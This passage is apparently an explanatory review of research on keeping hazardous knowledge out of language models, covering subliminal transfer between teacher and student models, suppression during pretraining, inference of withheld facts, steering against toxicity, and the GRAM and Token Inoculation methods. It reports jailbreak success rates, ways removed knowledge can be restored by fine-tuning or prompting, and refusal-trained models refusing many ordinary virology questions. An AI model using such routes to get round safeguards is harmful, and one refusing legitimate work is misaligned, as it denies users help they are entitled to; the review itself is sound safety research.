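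Later work has relaxed the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students and compared each with control students whose teachers lacked the preference. They counted a student as a clear case if its preference was stronger than every control's.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs that were clear cases | Median rise in those runs |
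|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is usually small. However, the largest rise with everything different was 61.1 points, and transfer even occurred between two model families in 14% of runs.

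Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared if the test prompt differed from the training prompt, and disappeared altogether when they updated all the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when updating all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

### Does technical knowledge pass the same way?

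A one-line instruction is enough to make a model prefer cats, and a slight shift in its outputs is enough to show that preference. Technical knowledge, such as virology, is very different because it consists of many separate facts and procedures, which no shift in a single direction would supply.

The closest evidence, from *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), concerns skills. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had this teacher answer 11,000 unrelated requests and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A student with the same base model reached 59.8% after training on the remaining answers. A Nemotron student, which had a different base, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, against 9.3% for a control.

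Qwen could already count letters a little, so the student may have been improving an existing skill. To rule this out, Dubiński and colleagues invented a task that no model could have trained on before. They generated a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and a teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict its outputs. The student then trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to general questions, with all digits removed. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best simple linear formula.

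That is a real but partial transfer of something quite technical, and it depended on the form of the training data. The student had to be trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher chose learned to answer with four numbers, but the numbers were worthless.

A teacher's probabilities can reveal information that is absent from its text, and a developer who screens only the text would miss it. Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities over text that never mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. Words related to the animal still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as in the untrained model. Removing animal names from the comparison of teacher and student probabilities sharply reduced the transfer of the preference, though some remained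 when teacher and student were the same model.

In one version of the distillation experiment, the student starts from random weights, so it lacks the condition under which hidden transfer is strong. It relearned Korean slowly, which suggests that little knowledge transferred this way. In the other version, UNDO, the student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher and learns from the teacher's probabilities, so both conditions that favour transfer are partly present. Lee and colleagues found that damaging the copy more made the student more robust. That could be because less knowledge survived in the copied weights or because the student had become less like its teacher, and the experiment doesn't show which.

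The teachers also differed, because those in the subliminal studies fully expressed the trait or skill, while an unlearned teacher suppresses its knowledge, which may leave a weaker trace in its outputs. None of these studies tested whether a body of scientific facts passes from teacher to student through unrelated data, and the partial results on much simpler skills make it seem unlikely that much would. A worried developer can choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's, which takes little effort and removes most of the known effect.

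### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Unlearning is applied after a model has acquired its knowledge, which may by then be spread through the weights. *DETER*, the method Glarou and Jaggi used to withhold medical knowledge, starts working against the subject while the model is still learning everything else.

They first filter the corpus as usual. They then pretrain on what remains, but after every 50 steps they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, chosen from the most medical 5% of the corpus. Gradient ascent did badly in ConceptGuard because it also ruined useful abilities. Here, ordinary training resumes after each ascent step and can repair most of that damage before the next one.

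Training software keeps a running record of recent changes to the weights and uses it to decide the next one. The results depended heavily on whether ordinary training and suppression shared this record. With a shared record, the model was far worse at medicine before fine-tuning, but nearly all of the extra deficit vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model also became much worse at biology. Keeping separate records gave a smaller medical deficit that lasted at least as well. As with RMU, a larger deficit before fine-tuning did not mean a more lasting one.

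The table compares four approaches at one billion parameters. The first column of figures shows how much medical text it took for a model to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. The last two show how much higher each model's loss was than the unfiltered model's on exam questions.

| Approach | Medical text needed to recover | Added loss, biology | Added loss, general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
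| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Redacting tokens | 0.23 million | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Adding RMU to a filtered model achieved very little and caused the largest loss in biology. Suppression's twentyfold gain came with only a modest extra loss in biology. Suppression's advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 13.5 times at 521 million. The researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the last step in that trend isn't an exact comparison.

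Filtering still helped. In the smallest models, suppression alone made medical knowledge harder to recover, but combining it with filtering gave a much better balance between resistance to recovery and general ability. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model trained on unfiltered text might have enough capacity to learn medicine despite the suppression.

All the models still recovered eventually. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and they did not test a narrow or truly hazardous subject. Suppression also depends more heavily on the classifier than filtering does, because when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless biology paper, filtering only leaves the paper out, while suppression trains the model away from its contents.

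## Can a model work out what was withheld?

Further training can teach a model the missing material, but the model can also gain it without any. It might infer the missing knowledge from hints scattered through the remaining documents, or combine things its developer wanted it to learn into something its developer did not. Somebody might also put the missing material in the prompt. The argument that a capable model could rederive whatever a filter removes depends on inference and combination. Researchers have tested both, mostly on toy problems.

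### Naming a city from its distances

A developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous fact may leave other documents that imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints in *Connecting the Dots*. They labeled Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on questions and answers about distances and directions that never named the city. One answer gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km.

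A single distance only places the city on a circle around Sydney. A circle around another known city crosses the first at two points at most, and a third circle usually shows which point is right. The researchers made this harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, which turns every circle into a band about 400 km wide. They also left out known cities within 2,000 km of the city, so that no short distance could reveal its location. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using about 5,000 training examples for each city.

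When asked to name the hidden city, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. Given one dish from the right country and four from nearby countries, they assigned the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers tried with both.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" to describe a model reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning, without the steps appearing anywhere in the text it is working on. In the city experiment, this reasoning probably happened during training, since GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer. A developer who read the training documents one by one, or watched the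 model's answers, would not see the inference happen.

The same approach worked on quite different problems. In one, a model could work out that a hidden function divided by three and rounded down after seeing many pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6. In another, each document recorded a single coin toss. Telling a coin with a 70% bias from one with an 80% bias takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers, and could tell which kind of coin it had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

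### Where the inference broke down

The researchers chose the five hidden cities because they are famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The model's existing familiarity with a place outweighed the evidence. If this holds more generally, obscure facts, which include a lot of hazardous detail, will be harder to infer than well-known ones.

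The models also did worse as the hidden rule became more complex. They could state most of the simple functions but struggled with ones that both multiplied and added. When a question required applying one hidden function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%.

The models also had less to work out than it might seem. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris is and what people eat there. It lacked only the link between Paris and a label, and a standing instruction specified that each label stood for a real city. A model that had never read about Paris might have worked out its rough coordinates from the distances, but not what people eat there. A filter that removes a subject removes the equivalent of all the information about Paris, not just its label.

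Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make this kind of inference in cases that mattered for safety. In real training data, the hints are also scattered among millions of irrelevant documents, though the variety of that data might help a model piece them together.

Later studies have found related effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and the model began to act more generally as if it came from the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they meet later. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested whether a model that had seen a < b and b < c only in training could conclude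 that a < c. They found that performance varied with the complexity of the task.

So models probably draw unstated conclusions from their training data fairly often. The conclusions in these studies concern a label, a style or a simple relation, and are much simpler than a body of technical knowledge. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are much less capable than current models, so their failures are weak evidence about what a model could infer today.

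### French from English pages

GPT-2 learned French from small pieces of it in its English training pages, so it did not have to reconstruct the withheld language from English alone. Rathi and Radford quote an example in which the writer admits to not being the cleverest man in the world, then adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The English half gives a good clue to the meaning of the French half.

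Fragments are also unusually useful for learning a language. Every French sentence illustrates the same grammar and many of the same words, so each one helps a model learn from the others. A thousand stray sentences might therefore teach it to form new ones. A result from one experiment helps much less in predicting the results of others, so a thousand stray measurements may teach a model only those measurements.

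### Blue triangles from blue circles

Sometimes a model has clearly learned every part of something and is missing only the combination. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using small diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, and either large or small. The models trained on four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property.

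The researchers counted how many properties separated each missing combination from the nearest one in the training data. A large blue triangle is one step away, because the models had seen a large blue circle and a large red triangle. A small blue triangle is two steps away. The models learned to draw all the missing combinations, starting with the nearer ones. After about ten passes through the data, they still drew almost everything in red, the most common colour. By about the 20th pass they could draw the blue shapes that were one step away, and around the 40th they could suddenly draw the small blue triangle.

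The improvement is sudden because a picture is correct only if its shape, colour and size are all correct, so the score is the product of three probabilities. A model that gets shape and size right 95% of the time each, but colour only 10% of the time, scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or 9%. If its accuracy on colour then rises to 95%, the score jumps to 86%.

Okawa and colleagues generalise this with a simple formula. Suppose a task needs *n* separate skills, and at each training step a model has probability *p* of acquiring any skill it lacks. The chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

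$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With *p* = 0.1, the model has a 65% chance of having any one skill after 10 steps but only a 12% chance of having a particular set of five. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 81%. A developer who tests only for the full combination could therefore see little sign of progress until shortly before the model has all five skills.

Some withheld combinations never appeared in a model's output. In one experiment, a property appeared in the training images only with triangles. The model treated the two as inseparable and drew triangles when asked for circles, and fine-tuning on some of the missing combinations did not fix this. Larger image generators have similar gaps. Stable Diffusion 2.1 can draw lizards in colours that probably never appeared on a lizard in its training data, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tends to change the background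 or the lighting instead. Okawa and colleagues suggest this is because pandas in photographs are always black and white.

The model also needed a minimum number of example triangles before it could change a shape. Okawa and colleagues find this encouraging for filtering, because a developer might not have to find every example. But about ten pictures were enough to teach the model to change a colour, and nobody yet knows how to work out the threshold for a real subject in advance. The researchers warn against applying results from coloured shapes directly to large models, although they saw a broadly similar order of learning in photographs of celebrities.

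Language models combine facts as well as images. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model can answer "Camilo José Cela" at once, though it has probably never read the two facts together. Evans also cites a 2025 study by Ye and others, who trained models from scratch on symbolic facts. The models first memorised the facts, then learned to combine familiar ones, and only later combined facts in ways that went beyond the training examples.

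### Facts that follow and facts someone had to find

The prizewinner follows from two other facts, and a small blue triangle follows from its parts. Many experimental results do not follow from anything else a model has read. Information theory gives an exact way to state the difference. Let *Y* be a withheld answer and *D* everything left in the training data. The conditional entropy

$$H(Y \mid D)$$

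is the uncertainty about *Y* that would remain even for a perfect reasoner who had read all of *D*. It is zero if the answer follows from the data, in which case a better reasoner has a better chance of finding it. If the data leave *k* equally likely answers, the entropy is log₂ *k* bits. Thinking harder cannot reduce it, so somebody has to run the experiment or look up the result.

Suppose a plant breeder tests 1,024 varieties of tomato and finds the only one that survives frost. A filter then removes the result from a model's training data. With no other relevant information, the model would need 10 bits to identify that variety. If ordinary botany rules out all but 32 varieties, the model still needs 5 bits and can only guess among those 32. But a second breeder who tested the 32 one at a time would need about 17 trials on average, instead of about 500 for all 1,024.

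The rederivation argument is therefore right that a strong reasoner can make many results much easier to rediscover, but wrong if it means that the reasoner could always state the missing result. That help may be what matters most if the person asking has a laboratory, and may matter much less if they don't.

Practical procedures tend to depend on many such results at once. For example, a pottery glaze might work only if the potter gets ten independent choices right. A model with an 80% chance of guessing each choice correctly would have only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. A potter can fire a test piece and try again, but each attempt takes time, and a failed piece may not show which choice was wrong.

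Many discoveries begin as guesses that existing knowledge makes plausible but does not prove. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes these guesses as a small frontier with a vast expanse of falsehoods beyond it. Even on the frontier, plausibility does not fully separate real discoveries from hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. So a model might state a withheld result correctly without giving its user any way to tell it from several equally plausible wrong answers.

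The line between the two kinds of fact can also move. Finding a protein's shape used to require an experiment, but a model that has learned from enough other proteins can now often predict it. Protein models trained without data on viruses kept more of their skill at predicting folded shapes than at predicting the effects of mutations. So whether a model can derive a fact depends on how many patterns the fact shares with the remaining data, and a developer may have to train the model to find out.

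### Models trained only on old text

A cutoff date works like a very broad filter, because it removes everything that people learned afterwards. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured its loss, or how badly it predicted the text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. These results are expected, since a model can't infer the outcome of a 1960 election from 1930 newspapers.

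Computer programming is a better test of derivation. The talkie model had never seen a computer program, but Levine and colleagues put a few example Python programs in its prompt and asked it to write new ones. One example encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its other successes were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than an otherwise identical model trained on modern web pages. Performance improved slowly but steadily as the models got larger.

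Part of that weakness comes from imperfect scans of old books, not from what the model had to derive. In one comparison, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones. The 1913 study notes that, in testing, a model's failure to recall later events is informative only if it can recall earlier ones.

A model can also seem to have worked out withheld information that was actually in its training data. Talkie knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, but it had not deduced them. Its developers had filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but a filter can miss modern documents with the wrong date and recent introductions or footnotes in old books. If a filtered model answers a hazardous question, its developer should probably check for leaks in the training data before crediting the model's reasoning.

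Levine and colleagues would eventually like to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test would be much harder than the cipher but still fair, because Einstein relied heavily on reasoning from principles.

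Tests on recent science give a rougher answer for modern models. *InquiTree* (2026) evaluated AI research agents on 30 papers and found that they faltered on work published after their training data ended. The main finding of *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) is stated in its title. Both papers date from the first half of 2026, and models have since become much better at original work, at least where they can reach an answer by reasoning.

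### Supplying what is missing

A model does not have to rebuild a fact that somebody gives it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits every attempt to withhold knowledge from a capable model, including a perfect one. They illustrate the problem with animals:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

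A developer who wants a model that cannot reason about tigers might remove every trace of them from its training data. The model would still know about cats, size and stripes, so a user could define a tiger in one sentence, under any name, and the model could reason about it as well as if nothing had been removed. The developer could prevent this by removing stripes too, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

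In their notation, *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after unlearning, and *X̂* is the withheld material. The claim is that for some prompt

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

so the cleaned model with the right prompt behaves like the original. Retraining from scratch on filtered data is the best that any unlearning method could hope to match, and the argument applies to that as well.

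Shumailov and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally, but the evidence from *Deep Ignorance* supports it, because its filtered models answered well once they had the relevant abstracts. The tiger is a favourable example, though, because the model already has all the parts and one sentence is enough to define it. A user has to know which tomato is frost-resistant before they can tell the model. When knowledge came from experiments, the prompt has to contain the results, so the user of a filtered model still has to find them. That is a real obstacle for a novice working alone, but a smaller one for someone whose agent can search the literature.

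Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They expect this screening to be imperfect because whether information is harmful can depend on what the user already has. Even a refusal can reveal information, because it indicates which questions are worth pursuing.

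## When the useful skill needs the real material

Some skills involve recognising a hazard without warning, so a model can't rely on a user to supply the missing facts. A moderation system has to spot abuse, and a program that defends software has to recognise an attack. Police classifiers for abuse imagery, for example, worked much better when trained on real files as well as lawful substitutes. Researchers have studied the problem most closely with toxic text, such as insults, threats and slurs, which they can collect legally and in bulk.

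### What a toxicity filter takes away

Developers filtered toxic text out of training data long before they worried about weapons. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of this filtering on models with 1.5 billion parameters. An automatic tool scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed everything above a cutoff, trying five different cutoffs. They also tried the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

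Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The researchers fine-tuned every model on real, labelled toxic examples before testing recognition, but this did not make up for what the filters had removed from the pretraining data. The opposite filter gave the best recognition on every test set.

Filtering also affected unrelated skills. The strictest cutoff removed 39% of the corpus and lowered average scores on question answering by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may explain the drop, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the opposite filter removed 8% of the corpus and raised the scores by 1.7%. Part of the reason may be that the tool often flagged good writing. Books, for instance, contain more strong language than most sources and score higher for quality.

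*So let's replace this phrase with insult* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) tested artificial insults as training data for rewriting toxic sentences politely, a task related to recognising them. Language models produced toxic versions of neutral sentences, and other models were trained on the pairs. These did up to 30% worse than models trained on human examples, because the generated text kept reusing a small set of insults. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that more carefully guided synthetic examples can be as useful as real ones when labelled data is scarce. However, its method adds to a real collection, so someone still has to gather the real material.

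### How toxic data can make a model easier to control

A model trained on a lot of abusive text may be better at detecting abuse but will presumably also produce more of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this matters less than it seems, because developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. The relevant measure is the model's toxicity after developers have tried to reduce it.

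Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. A model has more concepts than it has independent directions, so some have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

where each *v* is a direction of length one. The score is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. When the overlap is large, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from something harmless.

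The researchers first trained tiny models on artificial sequences, with 12 patterns to store in only four dimensions. When a pattern was rare in the training data, its representation overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the pattern became more common. If toxicity behaves the same way, filtering the data until toxicity is rare leaves the model with a representation of it that is heavily mixed with other concepts.

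To test this on language, the researchers trained models with one billion parameters on a cleaned web corpus, adding text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, training two models at each step. Simple classifiers detected toxicity better from the activations of the 25% model than from those of the clean model. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the 25% model had more individual components that detected toxicity very well.

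Those components matter for steering, a method that shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table shows toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. It also shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general ability.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
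|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model and barely raised its loss. With heavier steering, the advantage is less consistent. In the last two rows, where loss is about the same, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on the other set.

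Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models more toxic again. Training on pairs of better and worse answers also worked better after exposure to 4chan. After that training, the model with 10% 4chan text had a ToxiGen toxicity score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers showed little benefit.

This benefit depends on someone applying the steering. Without it, an automated jailbreak succeeded on about 80% of requests for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can leave out the steering, and would then be using the more toxic of the two models.

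Later work gives the idea partial support. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text only, then switched them at different points in training to a mixture that included rewritten harmful pages and refusals. Models that never switched were the most likely to complete harmful requests. Switching after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest models under ordinary use, while starting with the mixture made safe and harmful text easiest to tell apart in the models' activations. The models also saw different amounts of the mixture, but seeing more of it did not consistently make them safer.

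These models learned from harmful material that someone had rewritten or labelled, not from raw abuse. Raw material can do harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models behaved worse when their training data included discussion of misaligned AI, and that adding positive examples helped even without filtering.

### From a style of speech to technical knowledge

Li and colleagues leave open whether their result holds beyond toxicity, and there is good reason to doubt that it would hold for weapons. A model that has learned every slur but never outputs one behaves as its developer wanted, because the harm comes from using the slurs. An attacker seeking a dangerous laboratory method wants the knowledge itself, and steering leaves that knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies.

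The part of the argument about recognition may apply better here. A model needs some knowledge of virology to tell a question about vaccine storage from one about making a virus more dangerous, and Rathi and Radford's redacted models had trouble distinguishing branches of medicine.

Software defence is the clearest case of this difficulty, because any substitute that taught a model to find real flaws would also enable it to recognise ones worth attacking. Two teams have therefore tried training on the real material and controlling when the model can use it.

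### Confining each subject to a removable part

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to the layers thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Each module belongs to one dual-use subject. The output of such a layer is

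$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the ordinary part of the layer, $E_i$ is the module for subject *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. The model uses both its general weights and its virology module to make predictions on virology text. The module always learns from the errors, but the general weights learn from only some of those batches. The module therefore takes up most of the specialised knowledge, which the developer can later remove by deleting the module. On ordinary text, the software sometimes switches on a module at random so that general ability doesn't depend on whether the modules are present.

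In the main experiment, training still updated the general weights on about half of the dual-use batches, although Anthropic's summary describes those weights as frozen while the model learns virology. The developer can change this proportion. Raising it makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but leaves more knowledge of the subject in the model when the module is off.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary software. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, against 16 billion of general text. The researchers scored the models by the compute ratio:

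$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{training the ordinary model received in total}}$$

A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. A model can score well above zero on a subject it was never trained on, because much of the text is plain English. In a preliminary test on children's stories, a model trained without one topic still scored 0.65 on it, and GRAM with that topic's module removed scored 0.61.

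With real dual-use text, GRAM came close to filtering in what it kept and what it removed. Roland and colleagues needed five training runs to produce five filtered models, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM produced all five versions in one run, and several modules also worked well together, which gives 16 possible combinations. When the researchers tried to restore a removed subject by fine-tuning, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But that test used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

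The researchers did nearly as well with a simpler method, training one model on filtered data and then fine-tuning a small add-on for each subject without changing the original weights. Fine-tuning a full copy for each subject also worked, which supports O'Brien's proposal to give registered scientists a separately trained version. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active at once, and full copies are expensive to run if few people use them.

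GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half of the training data had no labels. Filtering and the add-ons treated unlabelled text as harmless, and the resulting models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. Every classifier misses some hazardous documents, and this would help with those. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document. The researchers list such errors as an open problem.

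They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to five billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and models without a subject fell further behind ordinary models as size increased. In a shorter account of the work, Roland and colleagues add that bigger models still did better than smaller ones on the removed subjects. The gap grew because ordinary models improved faster. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at five billion parameters did not fit the pattern of the other results.

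These scores measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether deleting a module would stop it from helping with a practical task. The researchers haven't yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot, and further training might blur the separation. Modules also can't solve entanglement. If defending software and attacking it use the same knowledge, both will end up in the cybersecurity module, and a customer gets both or neither. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

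### Tying hazardous answers to a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, leave the knowledge in the same weights as everything else. Their method, Token Inoculation, comes from the research laboratory of the internet company NAVER and works in two stages:

1. A finished model trains further on biology papers in which a special marker comes before each sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous.
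2. The model then trains on hazardous questions in two forms. When the marker is present, it learns to give the answer, and when the marker is absent, it learns to refuse.

The company running the model controls the marker and leaves it out when serving the public, so the model refuses. The idea extends inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the request and doesn't show it otherwise.

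The table gives results for the largest Qwen model. The last column averages MMLU scores in biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology.

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Token Inoculation and refusal training score below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers, so their low scores don't mean the knowledge is gone. Refusal training without the hazardous answers suppressed more but also made the model refuse a great many ordinary questions.

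Lee and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their method had the best balance of safety and usefulness on each. The model in the table scored about 18% on hazard questions and kept 93% of its original MMLU score. The other four scored 17% to 30% on hazard questions, and two of them kept only about 78% of their MMLU score.

Multiple-choice scores can also make a wrong answer look safe, so the team asked the questions without options and had other language models judge the replies. Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. RMU refused almost none and usually answered incorrectly, but the judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its replies, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation. Refusal training alone did better on this measure, at 3.5%, but it also refused 48% of ordinary virology questions. Token Inoculation refused 30% of them,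 which is still a high rate for a virologist using the model.

One further experiment bears directly on whether the toxicity result carries over. The researchers varied how many of the hazardous answers in the second stage were correct, from 30% to 100%, and kept the other training data the same. They then calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on ordinary questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

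A model scores 0 if it refuses both kinds of question equally often and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous ones. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 across 24 runs, and rose to 0.68 when the training answers were several sentences long. So hazardous knowledge seems to help a model refuse precisely in biology, as knowing toxic language helps it detect toxicity. The experiment gives no evidence that the knowledge becomes harder for an attacker to extract.

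Lee and colleagues similarly warn that preserving hazardous knowledge carries a risk of misuse if someone gets around the marker. Typing the marker into a question did not work, and slightly increased refusals. But they assume throughout that the attacker has no access to the weights, and they recommend the method as one safeguard among several.

### Who holds the data and the full model

The two methods make different demands on the developer, and they fail differently if the weights get out.

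| Method | Who handles the hazardous data | Who keeps the knowledge | If the weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The developer finds it and leaves it out | Nobody | The knowledge is missing until someone trains it back in |
| GRAM | The developer labels it and trains on it | The developer, in the full model | Similar to filtering if the modules are gone, full exposure if they are not |
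| Token Inoculation | The developer marks it and also needs hazardous questions with answers | Whoever runs the model | The new owner has both the knowledge and control of the marker |

Both alternatives to filtering require a developer to collect dangerous material and keep it secure. Doing this with published papers adds little risk. The risk would be much greater with the restricted biological data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep in secure environments, because a model trained there would retain some of the data's value when used elsewhere.

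A company using GRAM also has to protect a full model that would be worth stealing, but it can give most of its servers a copy with the modules deleted, so a settings mistake on those servers can't expose the hazardous knowledge. With Token Inoculation, every copy contains that knowledge, and safety depends on the marker and the learned refusals working everywhere.

Only GRAM offers much to a developer who wants to publish weights. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before release, so the developer could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The published model would still have the weaknesses of a filtered model, and defenders would have to depend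 on the developer for access to the missing knowledge.

### The censorship objection

If a developer can remove knowledge of virology from a model, a government can order the developer to remove knowledge of a massacre too. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that safety methods serve whatever values their owner chooses. Filtering worries them because it changes what a model knows and not just what it will say, which is also why it appeals to safety researchers. It also suits censors because simple keyword filters are good at removing specific facts and historical events, though removing a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated classifier.

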